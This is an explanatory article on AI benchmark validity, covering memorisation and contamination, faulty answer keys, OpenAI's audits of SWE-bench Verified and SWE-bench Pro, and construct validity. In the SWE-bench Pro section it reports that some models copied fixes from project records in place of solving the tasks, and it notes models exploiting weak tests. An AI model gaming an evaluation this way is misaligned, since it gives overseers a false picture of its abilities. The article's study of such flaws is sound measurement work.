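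In the third experiment, the models had to fill in a missing word in a question or reconstruct a missing wrong answer. They succeeded at one or the other, at least approximately, on 72.5% of the questions. Reddy M and Karmakar treat this as a sign of memorisation because a random guess would almost never be right. But a language model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence, because it was trained on a very similar task. It can also guess a wrong option from the other three if they follow a pattern. A fairer comparison would use questions that the models could not have seen.

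DeepSeek-R1's results also suggest a fault in the experiment. It scored close to chance on the original questions and got none of the 513 missing words right, while every other model got at least half. The researchers suggest that it had memorised the ideas in MMLU but not the exact words. A more likely explanation is that their software failed to read its answers, because even a model with no memory of the test should guess some words correctly.

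### How far memorisation could raise a score

Even if a model has memorised some answers, the effect on its score is limited. Suppose it would get a share p of the questions right without having seen them, and it remembers the answers to a share c, which are no easier or harder than the rest. Its score is then

s = p + c(1 − p)

| Score without memorised answers | Score if the model remembers 13.8% of answers | Score if it remembers 50% |
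|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66% | 80% |
| 75% | 78% | 88% |
| 90% | 91% | 95% |

Memorising 13.8% of the answers adds less than 2 points to a score of 90%, because the model would have got most of those questions right anyway. The same formula can be used to test the lead over experts on GPQA Diamond, where GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0% and the higher expert baseline is 81.2%. If the model were only as good as those experts, it would need to have memorised about 79% of the answers to score 96.0%. That is possible for a public test, but it is far more contamination than the web search found for MMLU.

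Memorisation can also make scale look more useful than it is. A model's storage capacity grows roughly in proportion to its parameters, so a larger model can probably remember more of the text it saw only a few times. Suppose a small and a large model can each answer 60% of new questions correctly, but the small one has memorised 10% of a test's answers and the large one 40%. They would score 64% and 76% on the test despite being equally good at new questions. Training both on the same text would not prevent this, so even the controlled scaling experiments could overstate how much size improves ability.

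There is little direct evidence about the size of this effect. GPT-4o filled in 62.1% of the missing words and GPT-4o-mini 50.0%, which fits the idea that larger models memorise more. But OpenAI hasn't published the size of either model, and GPT-4o may be better at guessing words.

### Tests written after training

The best way to avoid contamination is to test a model on questions written after it was trained. Zhang and colleagues used the 2025 AIME mathematics exam to check whether scores rose suspiciously once its problems were public. They compared each model's AIME score with its score on MATH-500, an older set of competition problems.

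1. Collect models with scores on both tests. MATH-500 was already public when all of them came out, so any of them could have trained on it. Only models released after 6 February 2025 could have trained on the new AIME problems.

2. Fit the formula

   ln(y / (1 − y)) = α + β ln(m / (1 − m)) + γA

   y is the AIME score and m is the MATH-500 score. A is 1 for models released after the exam and 0 for earlier ones.

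3. Check whether γ is above zero. If it is, later models did better on the AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict.

A hypothetical γ of 0.3 would raise an expected AIME score from 60% to 67%. The estimated γ was positive, but an estimate at least that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time if there were no real difference. The team compared 90 models and found no clear inflation, but says modest contamination is still possible.

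Developers may have given later models more practice on competition problems, which could raise γ without any contamination. If later models had also memorised more of MATH-500, both scores would be inflated and γ might not reveal the inflation. The result is therefore good evidence against very large inflation on this exam, but little evidence about tests that have been public for years.

Other new tests make it unlikely that memorisation explains most of the models' success. Gemini Deep Think earned its gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad on problems that were also new to the human contestants. Models also found nearly all the errors planted in clinical trial reports that were mostly too recent to have been in their training data. New problems can still resemble old ones, so these results don't show that a model could handle a completely unfamiliar kind of task.

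Contamination weakens both the claim that scaling improves performance and the claim that models outperform people. A new exam largely solves the problem for the comparison with people. To test the effect of scale, researchers would need to give new questions to models that differ only in size and check whether the larger ones keep the same advantage.

### Faulty questions

Models can also lose points on questions they answered correctly. One MMLU question in econometrics asks what a parsimonious model is. The official answer is a model that includes too many variables, but a parsimonious model uses as few as possible. Another question depends on an earlier question that the test doesn't include.

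In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) looked for such faults by checking which models got each question right. If a test measures a single ability, models that do well on the rest of the test should usually do well on any given question too. When this pattern is weak or reversed, the question may be faulty. The team had people review the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine tests. For medicine, Thai and mathematics, the reviewers had relevant expertise.

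The table gives the number of faulty questions they found and the smallest share of the whole test that this number implies.

| Test | Questions | Faulty among the 50 most suspicious | Minimum share of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, high-school mathematics | 271 | 2 | 0.7% |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 2 | 0.4% |
| MMLU, clinical knowledge | 252 | 6 | 2.4% |
| MMLU, professional medicine | 261 | 6 | 2.3% |
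| AIR-Bench (safety) | 5,693 | 9 | 0.2% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 998 | 23 | 2.3% |
| ThaiExam | 560 | 26 | 4.6% |
| MMLU, five other subjects | 565 | 31 | 5.5% |
| GSM8K | 997 | 42 | 4.2% |

Stanford HAI reports these counts as error rates of 2% to 42%, which makes the tests look much worse than the study shows. The 42 for GSM8K is a count out of the 50 most suspicious questions, not a percentage of the test. An earlier review had found 88 faulty questions in GSM8K, and the new review found another 16, which brings the known total to about 10%. The minimum shares in the table may be far below the true shares, because nobody reviewed the less suspicious questions.

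Many of GSM8K's faults are in the marking software. Truong and colleagues found about 30 faulty questions in the first 100. One had a wrong answer key and one was ambiguous. In the other 28, the software could mark a correct answer wrong because of its format, such as "$7.00" instead of "$7". Changing the software could fix this, and the questions could stay the same. Such faults can still have a large effect on how models compare. In an earlier study that the team cites, DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score on GSM8K before researchers corrected the test and the second-highest afterwards.

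### What errors do to the ceiling

If 10% of the answer keys are wrong, a model that is always right will score about 90%. More generally, suppose a share e of the keys is wrong. The model answers a share a of the sound questions correctly and happens to give the official answer to a share g of the faulty ones. Its score is

s = (1 − e)a + eg

The table shows the scores when e is 10%.

| Accuracy on sound questions | Score if it never gives the wrong official answer | Score if it always gives it |
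|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81.0% | 91.0% |
| 96% | 86.4% | 96.4% |
| 98% | 88.2% | 98.2% |
| 100% | 90.0% | 100.0% |

In the middle column, a model that improves from 96% to 98% on sound questions halves its real mistakes, but the share of all questions marked wrong falls only from 13.6% to 11.8%. Faulty answer keys can therefore make progress look nearly finished when models are still getting much more reliable. The last column describes a model that has memorised the answer key, including its mistakes. A score above the ceiling is evidence of contamination, unless the model could have guessed the key's wrong answers.

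### Two audits of programming tests

Both problems appear in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs from public software projects. A model must fix each bug, and a program tests the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found that 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

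In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test, for example, accepted only a function whose name wasn't in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't include.

OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because o3 often failed them, so the 59.4% applies only to that group, which makes about 82 of the full 500 tasks. If all 82 were impossible, a perfect programmer would score at most about 84%. The best published score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, so progress seemed slow partly because models were close to this limit.

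Some models also passed tasks that looked almost impossible, and GPT-5.2 passed 31 of them. In one case, its reasoning included an option called "edit_only", which the task didn't explicitly ask for, and noted that the option appeared in a later version of the software. In a test that used GPT-5 to question three models about the tasks, each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some of them. This is stronger evidence of contamination than a web search, because the models produced the text themselves. It still doesn't show how many of their solutions depended on memory.

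OpenAI then recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a July 2026 audit of the test's 731 public tasks. A review assisted by AI agents found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), a separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1%), and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

If about 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above about 70%. To score 80.3%, even a model that passed every sound task must also have passed 56 to 105 of the broken ones, depending on which review is right.

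Some flaws make tasks easier to pass. In 9.4% of the tasks, the most common problem the engineers found was weak tests, which can accept an incomplete solution. A model may also guess what an overly strict test requires, or find the answer in the project's records. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from those records instead of doing the tasks. Because some flaws raise scores and others lower them, adding the 30% back to a model's score would not correct it.

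Faulty questions weaken the evidence about scale mainly when scores are near the maximum, because they can hide gains from larger models. At lower scores, they are less likely to cause a large rise in scores, unless larger models are better at exploiting weak tests or remembering the official answers.

Faulty questions can distort the comparison between models and people if the people didn't answer the same questions. On MMLU, the expert estimate of 89.8% comes partly from results on real exams, so errors introduced when researchers compiled MMLU lower only the models' scores. On such a test, models could be further ahead of the experts than the scores show.

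### Does the test measure the same thing in a model?

Even a new test with perfect answer keys may not measure what its name suggests. Bean and colleagues define construct validity as how well a score supports claims about the ability or quality that the test is meant to measure. There are several ways to check it:

- Content validity depends on whether the questions cover every important part of the ability.
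- Predictive validity depends on whether the score predicts later performance.
- Convergent validity depends on whether the score agrees with other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity on whether it differs from scores on tests of other abilities.

A review of 445 papers from 2018 to 2024 found that 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity. Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete tasks from real life. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers often disagreed when they classified the same paper.

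Even if every question on a test is good, the overall score can depend on how many questions cover each subject. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner et al., 2025) points out that MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. The test has about 14,000 questions in total, so improving by 10 points in law adds about 1.3 points to the overall score, while the same improvement in chemistry adds only 0.2. There is no obvious reason why law should count almost six times as much as chemistry in a measure of general ability.

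Sühr and colleagues' main objection is to treating a score on a human test as a measure of the same trait in a model. Psychologists choose and score the questions based on how people answer them. In a standard statistical model, the score on question i is

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢT + εᵢ

T is the trait, such as mathematical ability. αᵢ is the expected score when T is zero, λᵢ is how much the score rises with T, and εᵢ is everything else that affects the answer. To compare people and models on T, each question must relate to T in the same way for both groups, which is called measurement invariance. A person and a model with the same ability must have the same chance of getting each question right. Suppose a person and a model get the same total, but the model solves the hard algebra problems and fails at simple counting, while the person does the reverse. Their equal totals would not mean that they have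 the same mathematical ability.

Personality tests show how a score can mislead. Suppose a model rates both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet" 4 out of 5. The test reverses the second answer to 2, so the average is 3, which is close to a typical human score. The model looks like an ordinary person, although it may have given the same answer to every question.

This argument is much stronger for personality tests than for ability tests. A personality questionnaire has no correct answers, but an equation does, and a model that solves it has succeeded whatever method it used. Sühr and colleagues agree that comparing models and people on the same test can help show what models can do. They object when researchers also conclude from the score that a model has human-like intelligence.

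### Hard exams and easy skills

People usually learn easier skills before harder ones, so an employer can assume that a mathematics medallist knows basic arithmetic. Models can acquire skills in a very different order. Stanford HAI contrasts Gemini Deep Think's olympiad gold medal with ClockBench, the clock-reading test on which models were far behind people in early 2026. The two results come from different models, but a high mathematics score didn't guarantee that a model could read a clock.

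Even within mathematics, an exam designed for people can leave out something that matters for models. The AIME doesn't allow calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. A strong human contestant could do longer calculations with enough time, so there is little need to test them. But Bean and colleagues warn that a model's success on these problems would not predict its performance with larger numbers.

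The opposing view is that a test is useful if it predicts success on other tasks, however the model reaches its answers. There is good evidence that scores on many tests predict scores on others. Zhang and colleagues found that three combinations of benchmark scores accounted for about 95% of the variation between models. Only one of these rose clearly with training compute, which suggests that scale mostly improves something the tests have in common. Ruan and colleagues used similar combinations to predict how stronger models would do on tasks left out of the calculation.

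Most of this evidence comes from predicting scores on one benchmark from scores on others, and all of these benchmarks could miss the same skills. Prediction can also fail when researchers test models with a questionnaire borrowed from psychology. Sühr and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jung and colleagues in which models' rankings on measures of sexism, racism and morality did not carry over to related tasks.

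A test can also predict which model is better without showing how good that model is. Suppose three models score 80%, 90% and 95% on an exam, but 5%, 10% and 12.5% on office work. The correlation is perfect, so the exam is a good guide to which model to choose. But the best model's 95% doesn't show that it could do the job. Similarly, real models that score above 90% on GPQA Diamond still fail most of the professional tasks in GDPx.

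Problems with validity therefore weaken the comparison with people much more than the claim that scale improves performance. If larger models do better on many different tests that also predict performance on new tasks, scale has improved their performance, even if nobody agrees on what to call the underlying ability. But a pattern found among models may not hold for people. On the Rosetta scale, for example, the average person ranked above the experts.
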